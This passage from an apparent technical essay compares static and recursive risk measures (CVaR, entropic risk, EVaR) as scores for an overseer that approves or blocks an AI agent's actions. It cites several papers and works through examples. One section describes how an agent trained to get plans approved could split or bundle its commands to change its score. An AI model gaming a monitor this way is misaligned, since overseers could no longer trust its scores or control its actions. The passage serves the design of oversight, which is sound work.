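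Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) that choose actions by the running risk level. In the case with the wrong action, the program's policy is to do nothing in state 1 at levels up to 50% and to take a risky action above that. The program calculates that the level stays at 50%, so the agent does nothing. But then the worst half of runs all lie in state 1, so the correct level there is 100%, at which the policy calls for the risky action. No level is consistent with both the policy and its true worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the program miscalculates a policy's risk exactly when such a conflict arises, and that it then always understates the risk. No conflict is possible if the policy does not depend on the running risk level.

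They also show that no single table of actions by state and running risk level can be best for every starting tail share. In the same example, starting shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a running risk level of 50% in state 1, but the best action there is different for each.

None of this work considers an overseer that blocks another agent's actions, so what follows is an inference from it. If the overseer only scores actions, or blocks them by a rule that ignores the running risk level, such as a ban on deleting production data, then the agent and overseer together behave as one fixed policy, and the running risk level gives the right score. If the overseer blocks an action because its score at the running risk level is too high, the agent will try something else. What happens next then depends on the running risk level, and in that situation the score can be too low.

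An overseer of that kind would do better to carry forward the harm done so far. It could also write out the complete plan, including each block and the agent's response to it, and score that plan from the start. But it would then have to predict what the agent will do when blocked, which is probably the least certain part of the calculation if the agent is a language model.

### What recent algorithms achieve

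Bäuerle and Ott's method is correct but awkward to use in training. The program can calculate how far a plan overran its allowance only at the end, which may be thousands of steps after the action responsible. Muni and colleagues also show that, for tasks with no fixed end, the method is guaranteed to converge only if the calculation starts from a narrow class of functions. With bounded functions, which most practical algorithms use, it can converge to zero everywhere, which gives no information about risk.

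Their remedy is to penalize each step by the overrun it adds. With an allowance of 2 and successive losses of 1, 3 and 4, the penalties are 0, 2 and 4, which add up to the final overrun of 6. The best plan stays the same, but the program gets a signal at every step, and the calculation converges from any bounded starting point. A single training run also covers every tail share. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's result because the algorithm tracks the accumulated loss, not the running risk level.

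The algorithm rounds the allowance to a grid, and Muni and colleagues bound the resulting error in the CVaR by

γ × (grid spacing) / ((1 − γ) α)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the calculation multiplies future losses for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5%, the bound is 1,980 times the grid spacing. To guarantee an error below $1,000, the grid would need steps of about 50 cents. Actual errors may be much smaller, and in their test the upper and lower estimates drew together as the grid became finer. That test was a simulated robot crossing a small map with craters, where each move cost 1 and each crater 10. As the tail share shrank, the robot took longer and safer routes.

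Other work replaces CVaR with spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail shares. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku train a policy by alternating two steps. They improve the policy while holding fixed the function that converts a total loss into a penalty, then update that function using the new policy's losses. They prove that the score never gets worse from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

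In a simulated trading task, their program gained 1.43 on average when they trained it on the average outcome, but it lost an average of 1.36 in its worst fifth of outcomes. When they trained it on CVaR, the average of that worst fifth, it lost only 0.21 there, but its overall average gain fell to 0.56. Weighting the two objectives equally gave an average gain of 1.11 and an average worst-fifth loss of 0.68.

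In a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, the program trained on the worst fifth of outcomes did worse in that fifth (an average loss of 13.5) than the one trained on the plain average (8.1). The results varied so much between training runs that this difference may be due to chance. Still, Moghimi and Ku name a likely contributing cause, known as blindness to success, in which a program that trains only on its worst outcomes learns nothing from the others. Their later paper extends the approach to learning from stored data, so that a program can learn to avoid accidents without having to cause them.

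### Objections to a fixed standard

A static measure scores the total loss over a run, but an always-on agent's run never ends, so it has no final total. One solution is to discount later losses, which keeps even an endless sum finite. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) follow the chosen risk preferences up to a planning horizon and then switch to minimising the plain expected loss. For smooth risk measures, they can bound how much the switch worsens the result, because discounting makes the remaining losses so small that risk aversion hardly matters.

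An overseer has reason not to discount later losses. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of $1 million at the thousandth step counts as $43, yet the agent can delete a database at that step as easily as at the first. It seems better to divide the work into fixed periods and apply a static measure to each. This also has a drawback, because the standard starts afresh each period. Allowing a 1% chance of disaster each month allows about an 11% chance over a year.

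A commitment can also be lost when the overseer that made it hands the run to another program, or to a person on the next shift. Moghimi and colleagues show that the successor can judge the original objective from any later step if it has the current state, the time and the accumulated total. For CVaR, the first overseer must also pass on its choice of z and α. The running risk level alone is not enough because, as Godbout and Durand found, the same level can require different actions depending on the starting tail share. If each overseer instead starts with a fresh allowance of 10, five of them can let an agent do harm of 50 without any of them recording an overrun. Even a complete hand-off can fail when nobody knows the harm done so far, since a leaked password, for example, may do no harm until someone uses it weeks later.

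The most direct objection to CVaR itself is that it ignores differences in harm below the threshold z and is risk-neutral above it. In the cloud-storage job, where z is 10, an agent that has done no harm can do 9 units of harm without affecting the score, so the overseer has no reason to prefer an action that does none. Once the harm has passed 10, every further unit counts the same, so the overseer treats a 1% chance of another 1,000 units as equal to a certain 10. It therefore stops being averse to rare disasters just when the run is going badly. If a disaster would end the run, the score stops rising once the disaster's probability exceeds α. An overseer whose limit is below the harm from the disaster will already have refused such a plan, but one that must choose the least bad of several such plans can't use CVaR to rank them.

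Spectral measures fix much of this. Putting some weight on the plain expected loss makes every harm count and distinguishes plans that differ only in how likely the disaster is. Putting weight on a smaller tail share keeps the overseer cautious for longer. If the storage job's score is half CVaR at 5% and half CVaR at 1%, there is a second threshold at 100, beyond which each unit of loss counts six times as much as it does between 10 and 100. After a loss of 20, a 1% chance of losing another 1,000 then counts 5.6 times as much as a certain loss of 10. The drawback is that the score is harder to explain to a manager than "the average damage in the worst 5% of runs", and someone has to justify each weight.

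## Building the score backwards, one step at a time

An overseer that holds to a static standard has to carry something through the run, either the remaining allowance of harm or the running risk level. A recursive measure needs neither. The overseer starts from the end of the run and works back:

1. For every state in which the agent might take its last action, take the CVaR of that action's loss.
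2. Go back one step. For each possible result of the action there, add the loss to the score of the state it leads to, and take the CVaR of that sum.
3. Repeat until the start of the run.

If Vₜ is the score in a state at step t, then

Vₜ = CVaR(loss of the step + Vₜ₊₁)

with a score of 0 once the run is over. Each CVaR covers only what can happen in a single step. Another one-step measure can take its place, and the measure may differ from step to step.

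### Why consistency requires this construction

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) credits Andrzej Ruszczyński with the theorem that a risk measure is time-consistent if and only if it is a chain of one-step measures. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves the key equivalence in a few lines, using only monotonicity, cash additivity and a score of zero for no loss.

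One direction starts from the recursive rule that a plan's score today equals today's score of its later score. Applying the rule one step at a time gives

ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρ₁(ρ₂(… X …)))

Each measure in this chain is a one-step measure because it acts on a number that the overseer will know one step later. For the other direction, if one plan scores no higher than another in every state at a later step, monotonicity preserves that ranking as each earlier measure in the chain is applied.

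The proof doesn't assume convexity, so it also applies to the recursive VaR that gave 10,000 dangerous actions a score of 0. Chaining one-step measures produces a consistent score even if the measures are poor.

Beiglböck and colleagues also show that if a time-consistent measure gives every possible loss a positive score, as recursive CVaR does, its scores at the start of the run determine all its later scores. So once an overseer picks such a measure for judging whole runs, there is at most one consistent rule for rescoring them.

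### What the overseer gains

An overseer with a recursive score never refuses a plan that it is bound to accept later, or accepts one that it is bound to refuse later. It can also plan by the Bellman principle, which is that the rest of a best plan, from any state the plan has reached, is a best plan from that state. Because lowering the score of a later state can never raise the score of an earlier one, the overseer can choose the best action in each state at the last step, treat those choices as settled, and then do the same for the step before.

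The overseer needs only the current state to choose the best option. Harm already done adds the same amount to every option's score, so it does not affect which is best. If a second overseer takes over halfway, it needs the state and the one-step rule, but not the allowance or the starting tail share.

Recursive CVaR also ensures that if the overseer accepts a plan, the chance that the next score exceeds its limit is below 5%. If the chance were 5% or higher, the worst 5% of next scores would all be above the limit, and so would their average. In the cloud-storage job, the overseer with a static score and a limit of 300 had to stop one in ten runs halfway through. The recursive score is 1,000, so the overseer would refuse the job at the start.

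But a job that is certain to destroy the customer data also scores 1,000, and this job has a 1% chance of destroying it. The state in which the agent has opened the production database scores 1,000 and has a 10% probability, so it fills all of the worst 5% at the first step.

With the data table, recursion makes the opposite error and accepts the plan at 2, although the worst 5% of runs lose 2.8 on average.

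### A thousand small losses, and one disaster

Two simple runs show where the harshness and the leniency come from. In both, each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a loss L, and α is 5%.

Suppose first that losses add up over 1,000 steps. The CVaR of one step is 0.001 × L / 0.05 = 0.02L. What happens at one step does not change the risk of the later ones, so their score is a fixed amount, and by cash additivity the steps simply add:

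recursive CVaR = 1,000 × 0.02L = 20L

The static score is far lower. Runs average one loss, and about 1.9% have four or more. The worst 5% consists of those runs and some with three losses, and their average loss is about 3.5L. The chance of reaching 20 losses is less than one in a billion billion.

If all 1,000 steps failed together, with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000L, the static score would be 20L. Recursive CVaR also gives that run 20L if the first step reveals the failure, so it cannot distinguish 1,000 independent risks from a single shared flaw. An overseer that does not know how an agent's errors are related may welcome this, because CVaR is subadditive and the static score therefore can't exceed 20L however the failures are related. But for an overseer with good reason to think the errors are independent, the recursive score is nearly six times the static score, and the ratio approaches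 20 as the run gets longer.

Now suppose that the loss is a disaster that ends the run, and that the run has at most 50 steps. At each step the worst 5% consists of the disaster, with probability p = 0.1%, and of the state in which the run goes on. So

Vₜ = (p/α) × L + (1 − p/α) × Vₜ₊₁

Each extra step closes 2% of the remaining gap between the score and L. Over n steps this gives

recursive CVaR = L × (1 − (1 − p/α)ⁿ)

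which is 0.64L for 50 steps. The chance of disaster over the run is 4.9%, so the static score is 0.049 × L / 0.05 = 0.98L. Here recursion is the more lenient measure. With a limit of 0.9L, the static score allows up to 46 steps and a 4.5% chance of disaster, while the recursive score allows 113 steps and a chance of 10.7%.

Recursive scoring is lenient here because at each step it counts survival as part of the bad tail, and survival still has a fairly low score. Its one advantage is that the score keeps rising after the static score levels off at L at the 52nd step. The recursive score is 0.87L after 100 steps and still below L after 500.

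### How far apart the two scores can be

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, set out to test a belief they had met among managers, that applying a risk measure again and again must overstate the risk. They found that it need not, even for CVaR. In their example the overseer looks at the worst 75% of 16 equally likely outcomes, which fall into four groups of four, and it learns the group first. With all losses set to 0 or 1, their two plans are:

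- Plan X loses 1 in 12 outcomes: all of two groups and half of the other two. Its static score is 1 and its recursive score 0.89.
- Plan Y loses 1 in nine outcomes, three in each of three groups. Its static score is 0.75 and its recursive score 1.

Recursive CVaR thus rates the plan with fewer losses as riskier, which is hard to defend if the overseer cares about the harm done by the end of the run.

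Iancu and colleagues then asked which chains do have a guaranteed relation to the static score. Besides CVaR, a chain can use the plain average or the worst case at one of its steps. The two running examples, scored backwards from the second step, give:

| Second step, then first step | Data table | Storage job |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, for comparison | 2.8 | 262 |
| CVaR, then CVaR | 2 | 1,000 |
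| CVaR, then average | 2 | 108 |
| Average, then CVaR | 2 | 132 |
| Worst case, then CVaR | 10 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, then worst case | 2 | 1,000 |

They prove that a chain with an average at either step never exceeds the static score, while a chain that takes the worst case at the second step never falls below it. Taking the worst case at the first step gives no such guarantee, as the data table shows.

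For chains made only of CVaRs, the tail shares decide the matter. The recursive score never exceeds the static one if the one-step shares, multiplied together, come to at least α. If they don't, and losses are never negative, the recursive score can exceed the static one by a factor of up to

α / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

With 5% at every step, the recursive score can be up to 20 times the static score for two steps, and each further step multiplies that limit by 20. A chain of misfortunes reaches the limit. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a warning, and after a warning a 5% chance of losing 1,000. The loss has a probability of 0.25% and a static score of 50. The recursive score is 1,000, because the loss makes up the worst 5% of outcomes after a warning, and the warning makes up the worst 5% of outcomes at the first step. A disaster that needs ten such misfortunes in a row has a chance of about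 one in ten trillion, but recursive CVaR gives it the same score as a certain disaster.

The recursive score's leniency is milder, at least over two steps. If losses are never negative, the static score is at most the recursive score plus the average of the later scores, and therefore at most twice the recursive score.

An overseer could try to correct the harshness by using larger one-step shares. For two steps, a share of 22.4% at each keeps the product at 5%, and the storage job scores 226, reasonably close to 262. This does not work for long runs. Over 1,000 steps, the equal share is 99.7%, which makes each one-step score almost the plain average, and the run with 1,000 small risks scores 1.003L, compared with a static score of 3.5L.

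The overseer could instead insist on a score that is never more lenient than the static one. Iancu and colleagues identify the tightest coherent and time-consistent measure that does this. It uses the ordinary CVaR at the start, but takes the worst case in any state that the run reaches with a probability of 95% or less. Each branch of the data-table plan has a probability of 50%, so state A and the plan both score 10. For an agent with access to a production database, the worst case is a disaster in almost every state, so an overseer using this measure would refuse nearly everything.

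The run-ending disaster is an exception. As long as survival is more than 95% likely, this measure uses a CVaR whose tail share shrinks with each safe step and equals the running risk level. The score for 50 steps is then the same as the static score, 0.98L. But the current state is no longer enough to compute the score, because the overseer must again keep track of the risk the agent has already survived.

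Iancu and colleagues prove that computing how close two measures are is NP-hard in general, even for a single step, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The comparison depends on whether some set of outcomes has exactly a given total probability, which is a classic hard problem about adding up numbers. For chains of CVaRs, the formula above gives the worst overstatement immediately. For the worst understatement, the running time of their algorithm grows as the number of branches raised to the square of the number of steps, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for two branches and ten steps.

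### The same loss, revealed differently

The chain of misfortunes has the same final distribution as a single action with a 0.25% chance of losing 1,000, yet the chain scores 1,000 and the single action scores 50. The scores differ only because the chain's outcome is revealed in two steps.

Beiglböck and colleagues give this dependence an exact form. They describe a run by its adapted law. This records how likely each final loss is, given what the overseer knows at the last step but one, then how likely each of those sets of probabilities is from the step before, and so on back to the start. Two runs with the same adapted law have the same losses with the same probabilities, and the overseer learns about them in the same way. For a time-consistent measure that gives every possible loss a positive score and meets a continuity condition, they prove two properties equivalent:

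- The starting score depends only on the adapted law.
- Each one-step score depends only on the probabilities of the next score, given what the overseer knows now.

Recursive CVaR fits this description. If the measure is also coherent, each of its one-step scores must be the highest of some set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail shares, so all such measures are built from CVaR. If the score had to depend only on the final distribution, essentially only the entropic measure would remain.

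To illustrate the gap between the two requirements, they compare two losses with the same probability, where the overseer learns the outcome of one at the first step and of the other at the second. A recursive measure may score them differently. For instance, if the tail share is 5% at the first step and 1% at the second, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 scores 200 when the first step settles it and 1,000 when the second does. If both steps use the same CVaR, the score is the same whether the overseer learns the outcome at the first step or the second, and it changes only if the overseer learns part of the outcome at each step.

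One can defend this on the grounds that a run that passes through a dangerous state is different from one that doesn't, because someone may have to act in that state. But an early warning usually makes a run safer by giving the overseer a chance to stop, and recursive CVaR can multiply the score by 20 because of that warning. The calculation includes the benefit only if the overseer counts stopping as an available action.

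For AI agents there is a more practical difficulty, which the mathematical work does not address. Someone has to decide what counts as a step, and often that is the agent or the software around it. If the agent searches for a copy of the data table and writes it in two separate commands, the overseer sees the result of the search, the recursive score is 2, and the plan passes a limit of 2.5. If it puts both commands into one script that reports only at the end, the score is 2.8 and the overseer refuses. The effect can go either way:

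| Run | Log entry after every action | One entry at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Data table | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 steps, losses add up | 20L | 3.5L |
| 50 steps, disaster ends the run | 0.64L | 0.98L |

Even without intending to deceive, an agent trained to get its plans approved could learn to write long scripts for the second kind of run and short commands for the other two. The overseer can prevent this by setting the checkpoints itself before the run starts.

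The recursive score depends less on the number of log entries than on what the overseer learns from them. If the overseer learns nothing about future losses from an entry, the next score is certain, and the score of a certain amount is that amount. Adding empty entries to a log therefore doesn't change the score. Similarly, if the harm stays hidden until the end, as with a leaked password that nobody has used yet, the whole run is in effect a single step, and recursive CVaR equals static CVaR. The two measures differ only to the extent that the overseer can see signs of harm before the end.

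### A comparison in option trading

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares neural networks trained on both standards. A simulated trader sells an option, worth about $12, that pays out in a year if a basket of four American bank shares is above $100. The trader hedges by trading the shares daily for 252 days. Zhang and Godin fitted the price model to ten years of market data and charged 0.1% on each trade. One policy minimised the static CVaR of the final loss. Six others minimised recursive CVaR, each using a different formula to train the network that estimates the risk.

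With a tail share of 5%, the static policy did best on the measure it was trained for, the average loss in the worst 5% of 10,000 test runs. It lost $4.16 on that measure, against $4.84 to $5.37 for the recursive policies. Across all runs, it made an average profit of $0.22, while the recursive policies lost about $1.10. The recursive policies' results varied less, with a standard deviation of $1.71 to $1.94 against $2.64 for the static policy.

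Zhang and Godin then tested the same policies on shorter periods, still measuring the average loss in the worst 5% of runs:

| Months to expiry | Static policy | Recursive policies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 3.93 to 4.37 |
| 6 | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 3.58 to 3.81 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

With six months or less remaining, every recursive policy did better than the static one. Zhang and Godin take this as a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives, and it is a fair one for anyone who may have to halt a run or hand it over partway. It does not show that the static policy failed, because that policy was not designed to meet a new 5% standard over the last two months.

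The comparison may also understate how well the static approach can perform. Zhang and Godin leave the trader's cash account out of the networks' inputs, reasoning that CVaR is cash-additive. This doesn't hurt a recursive policy, but a static policy needs the running total to calculate how much of its allowance is left, so it might have done even better with that information. On the other hand, part of the static policy's profit came from holding more of the shares, which tend to rise in price, and an agent that tidies databases has no similar income to offset its losses.

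At a tail share of 1%, four of the six recursive policies beat the static policy even on the measure it was trained to minimize, the average loss in the worst 1% of runs. The static policy averaged a loss of $9.42 in those runs, and the best recursive policy averaged $8.77. Zhang and Godin suspect that there were too few extreme outcomes to train on. They fixed the random seed, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between training runs.

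The recursive scores are hard to use as a measure of harm. At 5%, the networks estimated the recursive CVaR of their own policies at $108 to $138, while the static policy's static CVaR, calculated on the same basis, was about $16. At 1%, the recursive figure was 10 to 19 times the static one. A manager who read $138 as a likely bad outcome on a $12 option would be badly misled. The recursive score is useful for ranking plans, but a dollar limit on it means little.

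### What it takes to learn a recursive score

The direct way to estimate a recursive score is to simulate many next steps from each state, then many further steps from each of those. At α = 5%, it takes 20 samples from each state to expect one in the tail. Over ten steps, that makes 20^10, or about ten trillion, simulated paths.

Zhang and Godin avoid this by using elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if it is the only estimate that minimises some average penalty. CVaR is not elicitable by itself, but VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. A network can therefore learn to estimate both in each state from ordinary runs, by adjusting its estimates to reduce the penalty. To check the result, they trained a second set of networks with the nested simulations of Coache and Jaimungal. For one policy, the quick method gave 137 and the nested one gave 150. For another, trained with a different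 penalty, the quick method gave 108 where the nested one gave 154, an underestimate of 30%. Training also diverged unless they used a separate network for each day, trained the networks backwards in groups, and shifted the scores down between groups to keep them from growing too large.

A better algorithm can't remove the difficulty. The run of ten misfortunes has a recursive score of 1,000, while one with the same nine warnings that never ends in a loss has a score of 0. Only about one run in ten trillion would reveal the difference, so an overseer that can only watch complete runs has almost no chance of seeing it. An overseer that can restart the agent from any saved state needs only about 20 tries per step to see the next misfortune. Restarting is feasible in a sandbox, where engineers can restore a snapshot, but mostly impossible in a live company system.

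Yu and Shen use a gentler recursive measure that is easier to learn. It scores each step's loss with a mixture of the average and CVaR, then takes the plain average of those scores over the states the run might be in. The agent can learn it by maximising expected reward in the ordinary way, while also choosing a guess for the next step's VaR. They prove that, with discounting, each round of calculation multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, so standard algorithms converge.

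With CVaR alone at each step, this measure scores the storage job at 108 instead of 1,000 and gives the ten misfortunes almost no weight. Without discounting, its score for the disaster that ends the run is L/α times the chance of disaster, which comes to 0.98L over 50 steps, the same as the static score. But the measure has no upper limit, and over 100 steps it reaches 1.9L. An overseer that relied on it would prefer a certain disaster at the first step, which scores L, to a 9.5% chance of the same disaster spread over the 100 steps.

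## The entropic measure, which is both static and recursive

Static CVaR describes the harm of a whole run, but its scores can be inconsistent when the overseer rescores. Recursive CVaR is consistent but can be far from the harm the run actually does. With entropic risk, the overseer doesn't have to choose between the static and recursive forms, because computing it once for the whole run gives the same number as computing it backwards, step by step.

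Let ρₜ(L) be the entropic risk of the loss L, given what the overseer knows at step t. By definition, exp(γρₛ(L)) is the expected value of exp(γL) given what the overseer knows at a later step s. If the overseer now scores that later score at step t, it gets

ρₜ(ρₛ(L)) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γρₛ(L)), given step t] = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL), given step t] = ρₜ(L)

The exponential at step t cancels the logarithm at step s. The second equality then follows from the tower property of conditional expectation, which says that averaging within each later state and then over those states gives the overall average. Evaluating the measure at s first therefore doesn't change its value at t.

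For the original data-table plan with γ = 0.5, the score is 1.91 at the start, 1.81 in state A and 2 in state B. The starting score always lies between the lowest and highest later scores, so an overseer with a fixed limit never refuses a plan at the start that it would accept in every later state, or accepts one that it would refuse in every later state.

Entropic risk also adds up over independent steps. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of exp(γ(X + Y)) is the product of the two separate expected values, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

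ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

In a run of 1,000 independent steps, each with a 0.1% chance of losing L, each step scores 0.0063L when γL = 3, and the run scores 6.3L. Adding the step scores is only correct if the steps are independent. If one hidden flaw made all 1,000 steps fail together, again with a 0.1% chance, each step would still score 0.0063L, but the run would score 998L.

### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

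Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that no other measure combines these properties. In the version that Beiglböck and colleagues give for runs of two or more steps, the conditions are:

- The measure is monotone and cash-additive, and it scores zero when there is no loss.
- Every possible loss has a positive score.
- The measure is time-consistent.
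- The score at the start depends only on the probabilities of the final loss.
- New randomness can enter at every step, so that any distribution of losses can arise there.

Any measure that is both static and recursive is entropic risk for some γ. It becomes the expected loss at γ = 0 and the worst case at infinite γ. γ can also be negative, which describes an overseer that likes risk. The measure is coherent only at γ = 0 and infinite γ, so an overseer that also requires coherence must choose between the expected loss and the worst case.

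The 2009 proof needs an unlimited number of steps, because it imitates each loss with a random walk that stops at a suitable moment. In July 2026 Beiglböck and colleagues published a proof that needs only two steps:

1. Take a loss that is independent of everything the overseer learns at the first step. Its score can't change at that step. If some findings raised the score and others lowered it, we could let the loss occur only after a finding of one kind, or only after an equally likely finding of the other kind. The two resulting losses would have the same probabilities but different scores at the start, which the conditions forbid.
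2. Now let the first step choose at random among several gambles, and let the second step play the chosen one. Each gamble has a fixed score, so by time consistency we can put that score in the gamble's place without changing the score at the start.
3. Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti showed around 1930 that a score which allows this replacement is, apart from the worst case, a transformed average. One converts each loss with a fixed function u, takes the average, and converts back.
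4. By cash additivity, raising every loss by m must raise the score by m. Only two kinds of u achieve this. A straight line gives the expected loss and an exponential gives entropic risk.

An overseer who uses any other measure has to give up one of the conditions. Static CVaR is not time consistent. Recursive CVaR is, but its score depends on when information arrives as well as on the final loss. Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without cash additivity, and under some continuity conditions, the score can be a transformed average with any continuous, increasing function u.

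That last alternative deserves more attention than it gets. With u(x) = x², for example, the score of a non-negative loss is the square root of its average square. This score is time-consistent, doubles when every loss doubles, and is finite whenever the loss has a finite variance. However, the overseer must keep track of the harm already done, because it affects how much a further loss counts.

### What an overseer gains

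With entropic risk, the overseer sets one number, γ, and needs no allowance or running risk level. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the best plans under this measure depend only on the current state, while those for VaR or CVaR usually also depend on the history.

The agent also can't change the score by regrouping its work. The data-table plan scores 1.91 whether the agent searches and writes in separate commands or in one script.

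For a disaster that ends the run, the entropic score keeps rising as the disaster becomes more likely. With a loss of 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per action and γ = 0.01, the score is 701 for a run of 513 actions and 907 for a run of 5,000, while CVaR is 1,000 for both.

These advantages require a constant γ. Acciaio and Penner studied a γ that changes over time. If it falls during the run, the overseer may refuse a plan that it is certain to accept later, which is the reversal that lets a divided plan through. The opposite can happen if γ rises, with the overseer accepting a plan that it is certain to refuse later.

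With discounting, the static and recursive scores differ. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of losing L at the next step, γL = 10, and the discount factor is one half. Discounting the loss and then scoring it, as the static version does, gives 0.014L, while scoring the loss and then discounting the score, as the recursive version does, gives 0.157L. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) therefore treats the two as different objectives that are not directly comparable.

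### How much depends on γ

The run of 1,000 independent steps has an expected loss of 1L and a static CVaR of 3.5L. Its entropic score can be almost anything:

| γL | Score of the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7L |
| 3 | 6.3L |
| 5 | 27.5L |
| 10 | 314L |

Even 20 losses are practically impossible in this run, so 314L is not a realistic total loss. That figure is easier to interpret using a formula from Kupper and Schachermayer's proof. Entropic risk is the maximum, over all alternative probabilities, of the expected loss minus a penalty for how far those probabilities are from the real ones. The penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. At γL = 3, the alternative that gives this maximum raises the chance of a loss at each step from 0.1% to 2%. At γL = 10, the penalty is so small relative to the losses that the chance rises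 to 96%.

One way to choose γ is to set the highest acceptable probability of a particular disaster. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and the overseer's limit is 100. With γ = 0.001, the overseer accepts a probability of up to 6%, and with γ = 0.01, only about 1 in 13,000. But that choice also fixes how the overseer treats every smaller harm, because γ is the only parameter.

Moghimi and colleagues show the effect on an agent's plans in a small grid world with six prizes at different distances. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that maximises its average reward heads for an even chance of 70 or nothing. An agent with a risk parameter of 0.5 heads for an even chance of 40 or 10, and one with a risk parameter of 1.5 heads for a guaranteed 20.

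The unit of loss matters too, because entropic risk isn't positively homogeneous. With losses in thousands of dollars and γ = 0.5, the data-table plan scores 1.91, or $1,910, and passes a limit of $2,500. If someone switches the log to dollars and leaves γ at 0.5, the same plan scores $9,989 and fails. In millions of dollars, it scores about $1,050, its expected loss. Converting γ along with the losses (here to 0.0005 per dollar) removes this error, but the measure still isn't positively homogeneous, which *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists as one of its two main practical limitations. A company ten times as large, with every loss and every limit ten times as high, still gets different verdicts from the same γ.

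### Heavy tails, and a model of AI agents in finance

Entropic risk weights each loss by an exponential of its size, so the score is infinite if the probabilities of large losses shrink more slowly than the weights grow. This happens for any γ above zero if the loss is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is finite.

The problem has practical consequences in the setting studied by Nagaraj and Lee (2026). *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* models many AI agents that share one foundation model, so a single fault can affect them all. Harmful actions occur at random times, each with its own severity and reach, and one compromised agent can raise the rate of harmful actions by others.

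Nagaraj and Lee adopt entropic risk so that later scores won't contradict a decision to accept. In their two-step simulation, the recursive entropic score matched the static one to within 0.6%, while recursive CVaR was 49% higher than static CVaR. They present the CVaR gap as a failure of time consistency, but only the static version is inconsistent.

They also value reading the score as a worst case, since nobody knows the true rates of harm. In their example, the worst alternative makes harmful actions two-thirds more frequent and, on average, two-thirds more severe. Their entropic formula equals the worst case exactly only if the rates and the reach of harm stay constant. Otherwise, it is an upper limit for the alternatives they allow.

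If severities follow an exponential distribution with average m, and the overseer expects N incidents, their formula for the harm from incidents reduces to

N × m / (1 − γm)

This is twice the expected harm at γm = 0.5, ten times at 0.9, and infinite once γm reaches 1. With lognormal severities, the measure is infinite for every positive γ. As Nagaraj and Lee enlarged their simulated sample, the estimate went from 13.9 to 66.9, then 38.0, then 89.9, without settling. When they capped the severity, it settled at 2.72.

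They interpret the cap as prevention, meaning that someone removes the agent's ability to do the worst harm, as a bank can with a hard limit on transfers. But if the cap is only an assumption, it largely determines the score, just as the size of the worst loss did in the cloud-storage job with γ = 0.01.

All the numbers in the model are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting it to real deployments the central open problem. They also switch from entropic risk to CVaR for the part of the risk that remains however many agents there are, and their formula for that part relies on positive homogeneity, meaning that the score scales with the loss. The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem limits how far anyone could unify the two measures, because a score that has this property and meets all the theorem's conditions, including cash additivity, must be the expected loss or the worst case.

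### Entropic value at risk

The mathematician Amir Ahmadi-Javid proposed a repair in 2011 and 2012, as *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) recounts. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces the choice of γ with a tail share α:

EVaR(L) = the minimum over γ > 0 of (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] + (1/γ) log(1/α)

EVaR is coherent, so doubling every loss doubles the score, and *RASR* (2022) notes that EVaR's risk level has the same meaning as for VaR and CVaR. At the same α, EVaR is never below CVaR. For the 1,000 small independent losses it gives 4.3L, fairly close to the static CVaR of 3.5L. It scores rare disasters much higher than CVaR does. The storage job scores 769 instead of 262, and a single 0.1% chance of losing L scores 0.53L instead of 0.02L. For lognormal losses EVaR is still infinite, because every γ in the formula gives an infinite value.

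Unlike the entropic measure, EVaR is not time consistent. Suppose buying the data again in state B costs 7.7 instead of 2. The EVaR is then 7.7 in both states but 9.2 at the start, so an overseer with a limit of 8 would refuse the plan at the start but would accept the rest of it later in either state. Hau and colleagues show that splitting EVaR correctly across later states requires a different risk level in each, much like the running risk level for CVaR. EVaR also doesn't add up exactly over independent steps, as the entropic measure does.

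An overseer can recover consistency by finding the γ that gives the minimum at the start and keeping it throughout the run. *RASR* similarly finds the best plan by solving the entropic problem for different values of γ and keeping the best result. Any fixed γ gives an upper bound on EVaR, just as any fixed allowance z does on CVaR. If the overseer then permits only changes that don't raise the entropic score, the EVaR of the whole run stays at or below the figure the overseer first accepted. In effect, α becomes a way of choosing γ, which is about 0.0058 for the storage job.

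### How much data a learner needs

Entropic risk is easy to compute when the probabilities are known, but learning it from experience can take a very large number of samples, because the exponential gives great weight to outcomes that almost never appear in the data.

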